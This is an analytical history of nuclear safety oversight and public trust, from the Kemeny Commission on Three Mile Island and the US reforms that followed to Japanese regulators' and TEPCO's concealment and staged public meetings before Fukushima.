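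One such estimate was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the more than two million people living within 50 miles. The commissioners explained that this meant roughly a 50 percent chance that the accident would cause no additional cancer deaths, a 35 percent chance of one and a 12 percent chance of two. About 325,000 people in the same population would eventually die of cancer anyway, and that figure could be off by as much as 1,000. The commissioners concluded that the accident would cause either no cancer deaths or too few to detect.

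The percentages come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly *k* deaths as *m*^*k* × e^−*m* ÷ *k*! when the expected number of deaths is *m* and each death is a rare event independent of the others. The table applies this formula to the commission's estimate of 0.7 deaths and to figures three and ten times as high.

| Expected extra deaths | Chance of none | Chance of one | Chance of two | Chance of five or more |
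|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the commission's example) | 50% | 35% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 2.1 | 12% | 26% | 27% | 6% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% | 83% |

The 50 percent chance of no deaths depends heavily on the estimate of 0.7 deaths being right. If the true figure were ten times higher, somebody would almost certainly die. The claim that nobody could detect the deaths depends much less on that estimate, since seven more among 325,000 would also be undetectable.

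The explanation is easy to follow because the commissioners gave the result as numbers of people, which residents can picture, and compared it with deaths from the same disease in the same place. Rasmussen's team had compared reactors with cars and lightning in the 1975 summary, and critics saw the comparison as salesmanship. The commissioners also acknowledged that someone might die, and put the chance of exactly one death at better than one in three.

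Residents still could not check the commission's estimate of 0.7 deaths, which rests on measurements of the dose. Wasserman, a campaigner against nuclear power, attacks the estimate on this point in *Three Mile Island Killed People / Nuclear Industry's Despicable Regulatory Record* (2009). He points out that the radiation monitors on the plant's stack went off their scale and that the NRC later told Congress it did not know how much radiation had escaped. This is a fair objection to any precise figure for the release. But instruments outside the plant also recorded doses, and the commission's estimate would have to be about 1,400 times too low for the accident to have caused 1,000 deaths. A smaller number of extra deaths could be detectable if they were concentrated in a few towns downwind, but a total for everyone within 50 miles would hide them.

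In Field's poll eight months after the commission published its explanation, more than a third of the plant's nearest neighbors still thought they had received a dangerous dose or did not know whether they had. The report may have reassured some people, but nobody had asked the same question before it came out, so any change can't be measured. Many residents had probably never read it.

### The vote on new construction

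The commissioners called for fundamental changes at the NRC, but they did not ask it to stop issuing construction permits until it had made them. Kemeny (1979), in *Supplemental View by John G. Kemeny*, wrote that they had considered three versions of a temporary halt and that eight of the twelve had voted for at least one. No single version received the seven votes needed for a recommendation.

The moratorium proposal the commissioners discussed most would have stopped new permits until the commission, the NRC and Congress had finished their investigations and the President and Congress had had time to consider the results. Six commissioners voted for it, four voted against and two abstained. Kemeny voted for it and for a stronger version that got four votes. According to *Supplemental View by Russell W. Peterson*, six of the nine commissioners who voted on another proposal wanted to block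 permits for plants that did not follow the commission's advice to build far from large populations.

Pigford described the outcome very differently, writing that in its final consideration the commission had "repudiated the issue by a vote of eight to four". He was probably counting the vote on the stronger version, which had four supporters. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Pigford's suggests that the commission firmly rejected a halt, and Peterson's that a minority blocked one. Kemeny referred readers to the transcripts of the October meetings, where they could check the members' accounts.

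Pigford argued against a halt because the commission had not studied the cost of delay, the alternatives to nuclear power or the siting of reactors. This is a strong argument against the proposal on siting but a weaker one against the main version. Supporters of the main version only had to think that an agency they had just called unable to do its job should wait before approving more plants, not that reactors were too dangerous.

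### Critics on both sides

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader also complained mainly about the lack of a halt. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he quoted the commissioners' warning against improvements carried out in a "business as usual" atmosphere and asked why they had let business continue. He blamed Kemeny, citing unnamed "reliable sources" who said Kemeny had not worked hard enough to settle the differences between members. Kemeny's votes show that he wanted a halt, but not how hard he tried to get one.

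Nader also thought the commission had ignored the public's part in regulation. It had not recommended funding citizen groups to take part in licensing, or protecting employees who reported problems. It did propose an office of lawyers within the agency who would stay out of the informal negotiations with applicants and press safety issues at the hearings. These lawyers might have helped a resident near a proposed plant who doubted the agency's judgment, but they would still have worked for that agency. Nader's complaint seems right to me, especially since an outsider's questions had helped to tighten the cooling rules in 1973.

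Peterson went further and criticized the inquiry itself. He wrote that the commissioners and their staff were not free of the belief that nuclear power was adequately safe, which they had criticized in the NRC. They had not asked any of the country's technically qualified critics of nuclear safety to examine their work. He also predicted that a much more serious accident would happen "somewhere, sometime". The reactor at Chernobyl exploded less than seven years later, though in the Soviet Union, whose regulators the commission had never studied.

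Pigford thought the report too harsh. He pointed out that the safety equipment had worked and that the containment building had kept in nearly all the radioactivity. He added that, according to the staff's analyses, it would have done so even if the fuel had melted. Later inspection of the core showed that much of the fuel had melted, which nobody on the commission had known. This supported Pigford on the strength of the containment, but it also showed that the commission had underestimated the accident's severity.

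He also objected to the word "attitudes", which was central to the commission's main conclusion. He argued that nobody had examined attitudes directly and no rule could change them, so investigators should judge organizations by what they did. The commission's strongest evidence meets this standard because it concerns people ignoring a written warning. His objection to the commission's verdict on the rest of the industry was stronger. To his knowledge, the commission had questioned only one company not involved in the accident, and only on a narrow matter. The commissioners had partly conceded this by applying their verdict to the industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical".

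Devanney, a more recent defender of nuclear power, thinks the remedies were feeble. *TMI Lessons* argues that replacing five commissioners with one administrator and moving the staff into one building would not change officials' incentives. Nader, who wanted nuclear power stopped, had similarly complained that the Kemeny Commission cared about the agency's structure and neglected its accountability. But Devanney wants a regulator that takes account of society's need for cheap electricity at a tolerable risk, while Nader wanted one that answered to citizens. The Kemeny Commission would probably have thought Devanney's regulator too much like the old AEC.

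Other members besides Kemeny, Peterson and Pigford also wrote separately. Six commissioners published a joint statement, and Babbitt and Trunk each added one, according to the contents of U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), which records a joint hearing that House and Senate subcommittees held on October 31, the day after the commission delivered its report. Publishing so much disagreement let readers see which conclusions nearly all the members shared. Even Pigford, the report's severest critic among them, generally agreed with its conclusions and recommendations, and he thought that the NRC lacked clear safety goals and any effective system for learning from operating plants.

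### The NRC's own inquiry

The NRC also hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer from outside the agency, to lead an investigation, which reported in January 1980. An agency that picks and pays its own investigator invites suspicion, and Devanney questions whether either inquiry was fully independent. Even so, Rogovin's group told the NRC's commissioners that their agency, as then organized, could not manage an adequate national safety program. It said the main problems were in management, not hardware, warned that "it could happen again", and recommended a single administrator to run the agency.

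The agreement between the two inquiries is good evidence about the NRC, particularly because the NRC commissioned Rogovin's report and had reason to prefer a milder one. It is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, since both groups worked in the same months and must have relied on many of the same witnesses. Both also failed to recognize that a substantial amount of fuel had melted. Rogovin's group calculated that such melting would have begun if the staff had left the block valve open for another 30 to 60 minutes.

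In September 1980 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, published *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, which compared eight investigations of Three Mile Island. Most of the investigators agreed that equipment failures, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures had combined to cause the accident. The auditors added that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but, because of how it approached reactor design and licensing, had not considered most of them important.

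## What the United States changed after Three Mile Island, and whether confidence returned

President Carter answered the Kemeny Commission on December 7, 1979, less than six weeks after it reported. According to Walker, the White House staff and the agencies concerned had endorsed 38 of its 44 recommendations. Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, said he agreed with every recommendation in letter and spirit, but he did not adopt the most controversial one, which was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. He also refused a long halt to nuclear construction. Events in Iran had just shown the risk of depending on imported oil, and he said one nuclear plant could save 35,000 barrels a day. The NRC had already stopped issuing licenses while it reformed itself, and he urged it to finish within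 six months.

### The recommendations and the results

| What the Kemeny Commission proposed or criticized | What followed |
|---|---|
| Replace the five commissioners with one administrator | The five stayed, and the chairman gained executive powers |
| Create a presidential committee to oversee reactor safety | Carter created one in March 1980, with a life of about eighteen months |
| Study faults at operating plants systematically | The NRC opened an office to collect and assess operating data |
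| Rely less on what operators tell inspectors | The NRC put resident inspectors at every operating plant |
| Plan properly for emergencies | The NRC set planning zones of about 10 and 50 miles and made emergency plans a condition of new operating licenses |
| Train control-room staff better | The NRC tightened licensing for senior operators and required more practice on simulators |
| Make the industry set and enforce its own standards | The utilities founded INPO |

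Carter's advisers opposed having a single administrator run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because they thought it would make decisions more political and deprive the agency of competing views. No key member of Congress supported the idea either. Carter instead proposed that the chairman direct the agency's daily work and take charge in an emergency, according to the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC's commissioners told Congress that the plan would "worsen, rather than improve" their organization and lead to friction and distrust. Chairman John Ahearne, whose powers the plan would increase, presented that view in *Statement of John F. Ahearne* but disagreed with parts of it. Carter revised the plan in *Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, and it took effect later that year.

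The oversight committee had the weakest start. Carter set it up for six months in *Executive Order 12202* (1980) and extended it by a year in *Executive Order 12240* (1980). It was meant to tell the President and the public whether the NRC and the industry were keeping their promises, but many of those promises took most of a decade to carry out.

The NRC listed its promises in the TMI Action Plan, which it published in May 1980 and revised that August. Anyone could follow the items, but they needed to know what the agency meant by closing one. For example, one item asked whether the NRC should give up work unrelated to safety, such as licensing nuclear exports. The NRC's *Possible Elimination of Non-Safety Responsibilities* classes the item as resolved because the commissioners had made and published their decisions, although Congress never moved export licensing elsewhere.

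The NRC had begun stationing resident inspectors at plants in 1977, and it sped up the program after the accident. These inspectors can check an operator's claims for themselves by walking through the plant, reading its records and watching the control room, and neighbors can read their reports. Because inspectors may come to sympathize with people they work beside for years, the NRC moves them to another site after seven years at most.

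Emergency planning gave the public some power over reactor licensing. Planners prepare for people inhaling or being exposed to a radioactive plume within about 10 miles of a plant, and for contaminated food within 50 miles. The NRC could not force state or local governments to write plans, so a county that doubted that evacuation would work could obstruct a license. The Senate three times narrowly rejected bills to let federal officials write the plans instead.

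Suffolk County, New York, concluded in 1983 that residents could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The utility finished the plant but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had operated commercially. By then the NRC had weakened local governments' power to block plants this way, with a 1987 rule that let it accept a utility's own plan if local officials would not cooperate.

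### How INPO works

The chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a joint committee within two weeks of the accident. They understood that a bad accident at one company's plant could ruin all of them, and they wanted to limit the government's role in managing their plants. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations opened in January 1980 with an $11 million budget from the utilities and plans for a staff of two hundred.

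INPO writes standards for running a plant and sends a team to evaluate each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced people on loan from other companies, who know where a plant's weaknesses are likely to be. The team watches maintenance work, tests control-room crews on a simulator and questions staff at every level. It then reports its findings to the company's senior managers, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

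INPO does not publish the ratings, but it discusses them with the chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face others whose businesses he is putting at risk. One scholar whom Walker quotes called this "management by embarrassment". Poor ratings also carry a financial penalty, because the mutual company that insures the utilities' plants considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. If a company still does not improve, INPO can bypass its managers and go to the board of directors.

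In 1987 the NRC shut Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant on the Susquehanna downstream from Three Mile Island, after the discovery that operators and shift supervisors there routinely slept on duty. The plant stayed closed for two years, and INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, successfully pressed the company's board to replace its top executives. The case is good evidence that INPO can exert pressure. But the NRC's shutdown was also costing the company money every day, so the case doesn't show how far private pressure would have worked alone.

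### The argument over secrecy

INPO's defenders say that its evaluations are useful because they are secret. A shift supervisor will tell a visiting colleague about a bad procedure if it will get fixed, but may keep quiet if the answer could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. If evaluations were public, managers would dispute every criticism, and evaluators might hesitate to give a low rating that would hurt a company's share price.

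Critics reply that nobody outside the industry can tell whether the evaluations are candid. The utilities pay for INPO, supply many of its evaluators and sit on its board. Residents who suspect that INPO goes easy on its members can't check a rating against the findings behind it. An operator that cites a top rating is asking its neighbors to trust INPO as well as the company.

INPO gave the NRC some of its reports on events at plants on condition that they stay confidential. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group that Nader had founded, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC in 1992, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally release to the public. Because people could not read the reports, they had to rely on the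 NRC to make good use of them.

Both sides have a point, since evidence can be useful to engineers but not to the public. Walker reports that several safety indicators improved markedly after the mid-1980s, with fewer automatic shutdowns, fewer safety system failures and lower radiation doses for workers. The average share of time that plants were producing power also rose, from 50 to 60 percent in the 1970s to 70 percent a decade later. One would expect these improvements if INPO's method worked. But the NRC was tightening its requirements in the same years, and utilities had financial reasons to keep reactors running, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

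### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC publishes its own plant ratings. In April 2000 it replaced an older system of periodic grades, which the industry had criticized as subjective, with the Reactor Oversight Process. The new process uses figures that operators submit every quarter, on matters such as unplanned shutdowns, along with NRC inspectors' own findings. The inspectors also check samples of the operators' figures.

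When an inspector finds that an operator has fallen short, NRC staff judge how serious the failing was. If it affected equipment that protects the core, they estimate how much it increased the plant's core damage frequency.

| Color | Increase in core damage frequency per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
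| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

Suppose a backup pump was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, and the fault raised the plant's core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 per year during that time. The increase averaged over the year is 0.00001 × 0.2 = 0.000002, or 2 in 1,000,000, which makes the finding white. If the pump had been broken for only 30 days, the finding would be green. The color therefore depends on the probabilities in the risk model and on when the staff think the fault began. Operators can contest both before the NRC makes the color final. For subjects that a risk model doesn't cover, such as emergency drills, the staff use written decision charts.

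A white, yellow or red result leads to more inspections, and several such results can lead to a shutdown. The NRC posts each plant's results on its website, along with inspection reports and the plant's level of oversight. Residents of Middletown had nothing like this in 1979. Since 2004, though, the agency has withheld most details of security findings to avoid helping attackers. The colors can reflect only what inspectors examine, which matters more since the NRC began cutting inspections in 2025.

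### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, became the worst early failure of the new process. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of a reactor vessel. In 2001, after cracks turned up in the nozzles at a South Carolina plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to show that theirs were sound. Any cooling water that leaked out would contain boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel.

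FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refueling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, 2001, but the agency agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. In March workers found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

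Davis-Besse had a good record under the Reactor Oversight Process before the corrosion was discovered, and residents who looked up the plant in 2001 would have seen green ratings. Congress's auditors reported in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less closely because it considered Davis-Besse a good performer. They also found that NRC staff had known of several signs of leakage without recognizing what they meant. Resident inspectors were at the plant while the corrosion was going on. The agency did not rate the failure red until May 2003, about fifteen months after the reactor had shut down.

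False information from the operator was part of the cause. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog whose office Congress created in the late 1980s, also blamed the agency, concluding in December 2002 that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision to allow the extra weeks. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, disputed this. Pigford had argued in 1979 that weighing cost is part of a regulator's job. But a regulator can weigh cost properly only if it knows roughly what the risk is, and nobody at the NRC knew there was a hole.

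An NRC task force found that the agency and the industry had failed to follow up on earlier cases of boric acid corrosion at other plants. The NRC had set up an office for operating data to identify lessons from such cases, but had abolished it in the late 1990s and divided its work among other parts of the agency.

After the failure, the public system let outsiders learn who had agreed to the delay and why, because the inspector general, the auditors and the task force all published their reports. INPO's system could not have done this. The reports also gave people good reason to trust the color ratings less.

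### Confidence around Three Mile Island

Residents near Three Mile Island viewed the NRC favorably before most of these reforms took effect. Between April 2 and 8, 1979, Elizabethtown College polled 375 people within 15 miles of the plant, and 69 percent approved of the government's management of the emergency. Mountain West's survey that summer covered the usefulness of official information, and Flynn based much of a case study in *Socioeconomic Impacts of Nuclear Generating Stations* on it. Walker reports that 57 percent of respondents rated the NRC's information useful or extremely useful, compared with 11 percent for Metropolitan Edison's. By March 1980, however, only 32 percent of local residents approved of the government's handling of the accident.

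Walker thinks the drop had several causes, including the official inquiries, fear of radiation and uncertainty about the plant's future. He also points to the transcripts of the NRC's closed meetings during the crisis, which the commissioners had taped without expecting outsiders to read the transcripts soon. Congressional committees demanded the transcripts, and Representative Udall's staff gave them to reporters. Newspapers quoted the commissioners' confusion and their jokes, including Hendrie's remark after a hard press conference that he was against freedom of the press. It was reasonable for the public to lose confidence in the agency after learning more accurately how little it had known.

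The first large test of public trust after the accident was over radioactive krypton gas trapped in the damaged reactor's containment building. Workers could not stay inside for long until the gas was gone, and the NRC's staff wanted to release it slowly into the air. On March 19, 1980, about five hundred people packed a fire hall in Middletown, and some of them shouted "liar" and "murderer" at NRC officials. Harold Denton returned and said the health risk was trivial, but this time his assurance did not persuade residents.

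Governor Thornburgh then asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC, for its advice. Its experts concluded that venting the gas would not endanger anyone's health, although it would cause more stress. Thornburgh supported the release, which took fifteen days that summer, and the trade journal *Nucleonics Week* described the local mood as "stoical resolve, tinged with some anxiety and some irritation". This was hardly trust, but it suggests that people paid more attention to a safety claim when a known critic had checked it. No poll separated this effect from that of the governor's own support.

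### The fight over Unit 1

The accident did not damage the other reactor at Three Mile Island, Unit 1, which was shut down for refueling at the time. The NRC ordered it to stay shut until hearings settled whether the company could run it safely. Those hearings became the main local dispute over whether the company and the regulator had changed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Metropolitan Edison Company* (1981), a transcript of one day of the restart hearings, includes testimony by Kai Erikson, a Yale sociologist who had studied disasters. He appeared for the Anti-Nuclear Group Representing York, which opposed the restart. Russell Dynes, another disaster researcher, had argued from studies of more than a hundred emergencies that planning for a nuclear accident was much like planning for any other. Erikson replied that a flood has a clear end, while people exposed to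 radiation cannot see it and may never learn how much it has harmed them. Residents also trusted the authorities less because they felt misinformed in 1979. He expected many to leave earlier and travel farther than officials advised, and others to do nothing. If he was right, residents' distrust of officials made it unsafe to plan an evacuation on the assumption that people would follow instructions.

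Erikson's prediction about early departures matched what happened in 1979, when most of those who left did so without official advice. His prediction that others would freeze had less support, and he acknowledged that experts had too little experience of such accidents to speak with confidence. The NRC's commissioners had decided not to take evidence on residents' psychological state, so he could raise the subject only as a question about emergency plans.

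Another group, People Against Nuclear Energy, sued to make the NRC study the psychological harm of restarting the reactor, and won in the federal appeals court in January 1982. That May, voters in Dauphin, Cumberland and Lebanon counties opposed the restart by about two to one in a nonbinding referendum. In April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the appeals court's ruling. The justices accepted that psychological health counts as health, but held that federal environmental law covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. The fear in question came from the risk of an accident, which is not such a change. The Court therefore ruled that the NRC did not have to consider the fear under that law, without deciding whether the fear was reasonable.

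Opponents could then cite the company's conduct, which the NRC did have to consider. Agency investigators reported in August 1981 that two Unit 1 shift supervisors had cheated on licensing examinations, and the company found more cheating going back to 1979. In 1983 a grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison over coolant leak tests falsified at the damaged reactor before the accident. The company pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others. An emergency drill that November exposed major deficiencies.

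People who had voted against the restart in 1982 because they distrusted the company had better grounds for their distrust by 1983. The NRC's staff responded in August 1984 that the company had replaced the executives most responsible. The commissioners approved the restart four to one on May 29, 1985, although Thornburgh had asked for more time. James Asselstine dissented because he doubted the company's integrity. Unit 1 started up again that October, and about fifty people protested. The small turnout may mean that residents had come to accept the plant or that they no longer expected to stop it.

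Unit 1 ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. Its current owner, Constellation, announced in 2024 that it would reopen the reactor to supply power to Microsoft. The company cited a poll in which Pennsylvanians favored this by more than two to one, the reverse of the 1982 result. The comparison is loose, because only three counties in the area voted in 1982, while the poll was statewide and the company citing it wanted the restart. But the difference in method alone is unlikely to explain so large a swing.

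### What national polls show

After Three Mile Island, Americans turned against building new nuclear plants, but most did not want to close existing ones. In one national poll taken after the accident, 65 percent opposed shutting down all operating reactors. The figures below come from pollsters with no stake in the nuclear industry.

| Subject of the question | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building more nuclear plants | ABC News and the Washington Post | May 1986, just after Chernobyl: 78% opposed |
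| Shutting down operating plants | ABC News and the Washington Post | May 1986: 54% opposed, 41% in favor |
| Using nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity" | Gallup | In favor: 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010, 57% in 2012, 44% in 2016, 61% in 2025 |
| Building more nuclear plants | Pew Research Center | In favor: 43% in 2020, 59% in 2025 |

None of these questions mentions the NRC. People's answers depend on the price of other fuels, worries about climate change and, recently, rising demand for electricity. Support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls fell 18 points between 2010 and 2016 and then recovered almost all of that loss, but American oversight didn't change enough to explain the fall or the recovery. Gallup found 57 percent in favor just before the Fukushima accident and again a year later, which suggests that a foreign accident need not affect support much, although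 opposition rose steeply after Chernobyl.

Surveys by Ann Bisconti, whose firm has long polled for the nuclear industry, come closer to measuring trust in the NRC. In *Who Does the Public Trust on Nuclear Energy?*, Bisconti (2023) asked a national sample to rate ten sources as "excellent, good, fair, or poor" for accurate information on nuclear energy. The NRC was among the five most credible, along with a safety engineer at a local plant, a government laboratory scientist, a university professor and the Department of Energy. Her surveys from 2005 to 2015 of people living near nuclear plants also found high trust in the NRC. Brochures from the local plant were one of the two sources these residents rated highest, which Bisconti takes as a sign that residents trust the plants as neighbors.

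The industry connection is a reason for caution, but the result is plausible. Independent pollsters working for the utility also found in 1980 and 1981 that Pennsylvanians rated the NRC far above the company. The main weakness is the question, because someone can think the NRC gives accurate information but is too lenient with operators. The plant surveys also cover only people who still live near a plant. The most fearful residents may have moved away, and those who remain often depend on the plant for jobs and taxes.

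These surveys can't show whether confidence in the NRC recovered after Three Mile Island, because Harris, Field and Bisconti each asked about the agency in different words. Measuring a trend would require asking similar samples the same question about the NRC before 1979 and regularly afterwards. Without that, the rise in support for nuclear power is weak evidence that the reforms restored public confidence in the agency. The better safety record may have helped indirectly, because for more than forty years no American reactor has had another meltdown to remind people of Three Mile Island.

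## Official safety assurances in Japan before and during the Fukushima accident

Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power in one ministry for more than a generation after the United States separated them. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped the utilities expand nuclear power and also regulated their reactors. In January 2001 it became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and a new agency inside the ministry, NISA, took over regulation. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to double-check that work. But according to Vivoda and Graetz (2015), *Nuclear Policy and Regulation in Japan after Fukushima*, the industry ministry gradually extended its influence over safety until the commission only reviewed what the ministry had done.

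NISA also inherited MITI's unfinished work, including a six-month-old letter from a man who said he had signed a false inspection report at Fukushima Daiichi.

### The safety myth

Japanese regulators and utilities told people that nuclear power was guaranteed to be safe, a claim that critics call the "safety myth", whereas American regulators promised "reasonable assurance" and argued in public about probabilities. After the Fukushima accident, the National Diet of Japan, the country's parliament, set up an independent commission. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes the effects of this guarantee.

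An operator that has promised complete safety finds it hard to justify improvements such as a sea wall, because it must explain why a safe plant needs one. If it had admitted a small risk, it could explain that the wall reduces that risk.

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its emergency guidelines to match new international standards. According to the Diet commission, members of the Nuclear Safety Commission feared that residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe would worry if officials now proposed more protection, and that this worry would turn people against a plan to burn MOX fuel, a mixture of plutonium and uranium, in ordinary reactors. The guidelines then set an emergency zone of only 8 to 10 kilometers around a plant. Nakagawa writes in *Has Japan Overcome the Impact of Fukushima?* that the Nuclear Safety Commission tried to change this range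 in 2006 but gave up because NISA objected. In March 2011 the government had to evacuate everyone within 20 kilometers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

Utilities also had a legal reason to avoid admitting risk. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, fought new safety rules partly because they would weaken its position in lawsuits. If a regulator orders stronger protection, people suing to close a plant can argue that the old protection was inadequate. TEPCO's managers kept a list of risks to the nuclear business that included lower reactor output and the loss of public trust after a natural disaster. They never listed a severe accident, explaining that the plant department dealt with safety.

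Fear of alarming people was probably not the only reason for inaction. New rules could also have interrupted plant operations, and cost alone might have made TEPCO resist them. In 2008 its managers put off acting on an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi, where the site stood 10 meters above the sea. Okuyama recounts in *TEPCO and its governance* that the public learned the details only from 2017, through court cases. Officials' failure to widen the emergency zone is better evidence that they withheld protection to preserve public acceptance, since widening it on paper would not have required shutting down a reactor.

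### The whistleblower of 2000

On July 3, 2000, MITI received a letter from a man living in the United States who had inspected reactors for General Electric (GE), whose Japanese subsidiary did such work for TEPCO. He wrote that he had been made to sign a report on a 1989 inspection of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. The report left out six cracks in the steam dryer, serious enough to require replacing it. The dates below come from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), an official account of the affair, and from TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*.

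| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2000 | MITI telephones TEPCO and asks it to check the claim |
| November 13, 2000 | The informant sends MITI a second report, about a wrench left in a reactor |
| December 25, 2000 | MITI sends TEPCO a written request about both reports |
| June 6, 2001 | NISA suggests that TEPCO ask GE for information |
| October 11, 2001 | NISA decides to ask GE itself |
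| March 19, 2002 | GE tells NISA that other inspection reports may be false |
| August 29, 2002 | NISA and TEPCO tell the public about 29 suspected cases |

The public therefore waited almost 26 months. The regulator first asked the accused company whether the accusation was true, and took 15 months to decide to question GE, which had done the inspections. Officials examined records and equipment at the plant but could not confirm the claim. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*, citing unnamed sources, reports that they failed because TEPCO had destroyed the records and repaired the equipment.

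NIRS, an antinuclear group, quotes NISA as saying the delay occurred because the agency needed time to protect the whistleblower and did not know whether it had the right to investigate. The second reason is partly plausible, since Japan had only just passed a law protecting such informants, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that this was the first letter under it. But by December 2000 MITI was already citing the law's reporting rule to TEPCO, so uncertainty about its powers can hardly explain the next twenty months of delay.

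The claim that regulators were protecting the informant is harder to believe. With its request of December 25, the ministry sent TEPCO documents with his signature and records of conversations that named him, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). The newspaper blamed NISA, but NISA did not exist until twelve days later, so the leak came from the MITI office whose work NISA took over.

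METI's own review committee called it "extremely inappropriate" for officials to pass on the informant's name and other personal details, because TEPCO did not need this information to check its records. The informant had asked in August to remain anonymous, but in November he said that the people concerned could know who he was. His consent gives the officials a partial defense but does not answer the committee's objection. The committee also thought that officials should have contacted him directly much sooner and used their legal power to demand a report from TEPCO. It doubted that they had ever meant to publish promptly.

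### What TEPCO had hidden

NISA's investigators found problems with 16 of the 29 cases. In six of them, TEPCO might have broken technical standards or record-keeping rules. Neither NISA nor TEPCO thought the affected equipment still in use posed an immediate danger. TEPCO's internal investigators reported that maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and preferred not to tell the government about faults they considered harmless. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and METI disciplined six officials, including the head of NISA.

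That October, TEPCO disclosed that workers had secretly pumped compressed air into the containment around the Unit 1 reactor during government inspections in 1991 and 1992. The utility had to show that the containment leaked no more than 0.5 percent a day, and the air made the leakage look smaller than it was. This was worse than the other cases, in which TEPCO had falsified records of its own inspections, because it deceived the state inspectors on whom residents had to rely.

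The ministry responded to TEPCO's faked leak tests by planning to order Unit 1 shut for a year, so Vivoda and Graetz are not quite right that the company incurred no sanctions over its false reports. The Nuclear Safety Commission also issued its first formal recommendation, on how METI should restore trust in nuclear safety.

TEPCO promised to be more open, according to *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis*, but its 2002 disclosures were incomplete. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reports that in January 2007, more than four years later, the company admitted to falsifying technical data on nearly 200 more occasions between 1977 and 2002.

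### Planted supporters

The government also held public meetings near nuclear plants about plans to use MOX fuel, which the Nuclear Safety Commission had feared its new emergency guidelines would endanger. The meetings gave residents a rare chance to challenge officials' safety claims in person, but NISA asked utilities to fill them with supporters.

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Kyushu Electric was trying to restart its Genkai plant. One of its officials had employees of an affiliated company send supportive emails to a public forum on the restart. This deception led METI to ask seven utilities about 35 government forums held over the previous five years, according to the Japan Disasters Archive's *Nuclear regulator asked utility to push nuclear power in public forum*. On July 29, some of the utilities replied that NISA had asked for their help. Shikoku Electric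 said it had asked 364 employees of the company and its affiliates to attend a meeting about its Ikata plant.

Chubu Electric gave a similar account of a 2007 meeting about its Hamaoka plant. The Japan Times' *Utility says NISA sought plants to talk up MOX bid* (2011) reports the company's claim that NISA asked it to write supportive or neutral questions and hand them out to audience members. Chubu refused to plant the questions, but IEEE Spectrum's *Japanese nuclear agency and utilities tried to manipulate public opinion* reports that it did email staff asking them to attend, which left fewer seats for the public. Chubu's refusal shows that a utility could recognize the request as improper and reject it. A NISA official who had spoken at the meeting also called the request inappropriate once it became public.

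METI appointed a panel under Takashi Oizumi, a former senior prosecutor, to investigate. Its interim findings, in The Japan Times' *Panel confirms fix was in at nuclear public meetings* (2011), placed the initiative with the regulator:

- For the meetings on Genkai in 2005 and Ikata in 2006, the director of NISA's public relations office told the utilities to have employees or associates attend and give opinions.
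- For the Hamaoka meeting in 2007, another member of the public relations staff asked Chubu to draw a crowd and draft questions.
- At Ikata, 15 people spoke or asked questions, and Shikoku Electric had arranged for 10 of them to do so.

Japan Press Weekly (2011), which is linked to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that the panel later found government manipulation at seven meetings involving five utilities. Tetsunari Iida, who directs a research institute critical of nuclear power, told IEEE Spectrum that officials and utilities had managed such meetings for decades. The panel looked back only about five years, so it could not confirm or refute his claim.

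Planting speakers was worse than giving a one-sided presentation, because residents at Ikata could allow for an official's bias but had no reason to suspect other members of the audience. They would also have left thinking their neighbors were less worried than they really were. For the same reason, the government could not use the meetings to gauge opposition.
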